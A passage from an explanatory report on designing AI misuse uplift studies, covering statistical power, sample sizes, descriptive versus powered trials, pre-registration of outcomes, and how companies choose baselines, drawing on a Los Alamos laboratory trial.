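| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group, 5% limit | People per group, 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | about 50 | about 80 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 | about 730 |
| 8% | 10% | about 3,200 | about 5,400 |

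Few uplift studies are large enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent. The 16 studies in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. A study of the median size, with 55 people in each group, would have about a one in six chance of detecting that rise. It would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise only if AI raised the success rate from 5 to about 23 per cent.

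Large groups are especially time-consuming in laboratory studies. Hong and colleagues gave each of their 153 beginners up to 156 hours, for a maximum of about 24,000 hours in total. With the same limit per person, two groups of 430 would need up to about 134,000 hours, and a third group of that size would add up to about 67,000.

A stronger baseline also usually leaves a smaller difference to detect. Suppose 5 per cent of beginners succeed with the internet, 8 per cent with the internet and a human tutor, and 10 per cent with the internet and AI. A study would need 430 people per group to show that AI beats the internet alone, but 3,200 per group to show that it beats the tutor.

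A third group of 430 would still be useful. If AI led the tutor by 2 points in such a study, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about minus 2 to plus 6. Researchers couldn't say which was better, but they could rule out a lead much above 6 points. That may be enough for a government deciding whether AI gives beginners something they couldn't get from a tutor.

Both comparisons can use the same AI group, so a three-group trial needs 1,290 people, compared with 1,720 for two separate trials. Making two comparisons raises the risk of a false positive. Halving the allowed false-positive rate for each comparison corrects for this, but increases the number of people needed per group from 430 to about 520.

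Giving each person several short tasks can reduce the cost further. Ten tasks done by one person provide less information than one task done by each of ten people, because an able person tends to do well on all of them. If the correlation between a person's results on different tasks is 0.2, about 120 people doing ten tasks each provide as much information as 430 people doing one each. Giving each person several tasks works for written questions, but not for an eight-week laboratory project.

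### Powered trials or rich description

Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos doubt that researchers should pursue statistical power at all, and argue for "description over power". They think formal hypothesis tests make little sense in uplift studies because people differ so much in ability, temperament and motivation, and because success is so hard to measure. They would instead divide the work into stages, record the mistakes people make at each one, and treat observations of how people use the AI as a main result.

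In their own trial, such observation revealed problems that a success rate would not have shown. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak told volunteers to press red buttons on equipment that had none. Volunteers also found the video and voice features distracting. The later model, o1, seemed to avoid inventing buttons, but its long answers slowed people down. Some of these problems suggest possible safeguards, such as having models refuse to give detailed instructions for certain equipment.

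However, the trial guidelines tell researchers to calculate the sample size in advance and warn that small studies exaggerate effects. In a study with 55 people per group and a true rise from 5 to 10 per cent, a measured gain would have to be about 10 points to be statistically significant. The study would therefore either miss the effect or report it as at least twice its real size.

Romero-Severson and colleagues' rule of thumb for sample size is to divide 1 by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1 per cent chance of giving up after each failure, the rule gives an AI group of about 100 people, because such a person would keep trying long enough to benefit from help that works only once in 100 attempts. But a group of 100 has only a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one such success, and raising that to 95 per cent would take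 about 300 people. A success in the AI group also shows no uplift unless a similar control group does worse.

They also say that uplift results don't currently feed into yes-or-no decisions. This is hard to reconcile with company frameworks, which require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. A small descriptive study is a poor basis for deciding that a model is below the threshold. If none of five people succeeds with AI, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent.

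The two sides' proposals overlap. The trial guidelines also recommend interviews, screen recordings and chat logs, and the Los Alamos team wants a few large studies, possibly run by a consortium, from which researchers could build cheaper tests for later models. Small observational studies are good for finding out where people get stuck and which tasks are worth testing. A company claiming that its model adds little needs a study large enough to detect the amount of uplift that would worry it, or at least a confidence interval that excludes that much uplift.

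### Fixing the choice in advance

The Los Alamos trial also shows how much a result can depend on what researchers decide to count. Each group had five people.

| What counts as success | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing on the first attempt | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Finishing within two attempts | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Finishing within two attempts, with the protein confirmed | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

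This was an openly described pilot, and the paper gives every participant's results. But a researcher who saw the results first could choose whether to report that the success rate tripled or that it rose by a third. A team could choose its baseline the same way, by running three conventional tools and reporting only the weakest.

Under the trial guidelines, researchers should register their plan and name one main outcome before collecting data. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to say what evidence would have changed their conclusions, and whether they had registered this publicly or with a credible third party. None of the three reports Reed and colleagues examined gave any such concrete conditions.

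For a comparison of programs, the registered plan should include the version of each tool, who will configure it, the budget and when counting stops. If a better conventional tool appears before a long study ends, researchers should add it and still report the result against the original tool, so that nobody can use the update to replace an inconvenient baseline.

### Secrecy and self-chosen baselines

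Some details of a misuse study could help an attacker, and others are commercially sensitive. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that "it's often very difficult to know what was actually done", including whether participants had a day or a week. The interviewees suggested giving different readers different levels of detail and having advisory boards judge what is dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues would let a company leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement.

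These arrangements make sense for the tasks themselves, but publishing the basic facts about a baseline is rarely dangerous. A company can keep every question in a biology test secret and still report that 12 people with biology degrees took it, with two days, a search engine and a bonus for good work.

Researchers also leave out such facts when they have nothing to hide. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports for 101 tests in which AI models answer questions about images. Forty-nine included a human baseline, but only one of those stated a time limit for the participants. These omissions seem more likely to come from habit than from secrecy, and a reporting checklist could change that habit with little effort.

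A company that chooses its own baseline is harder to handle, because its interests may favour either a weak or a strong baseline. Academics who have built a neural password guesser benefit from a weak baseline, which makes their program look better. A company that hopes to avoid stricter safeguards benefits from a small measured uplift, so it may prefer an unusually strong control group or an AI group that uses the model badly. Requiring the strongest possible baseline would correct the academics' bias but could make the company's worse.

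The trial guidelines call for researchers to disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing. The Los Alamos paper does this. It reports that OpenAI provided access to its models and that two people there gave technical help. Disclosure alerts readers to a possible bias, but it doesn't give them a second comparison.

The company could register its own baseline, and an outside body, such as a government institute or an independent group, could add a second before anyone saw the results. For a password or bug-finding test, the second baseline might be another program run on the same targets. For a laboratory trial, it might be a group with a human tutor working on a single task, such as cell culture, where enough people succeed for a difference to show.
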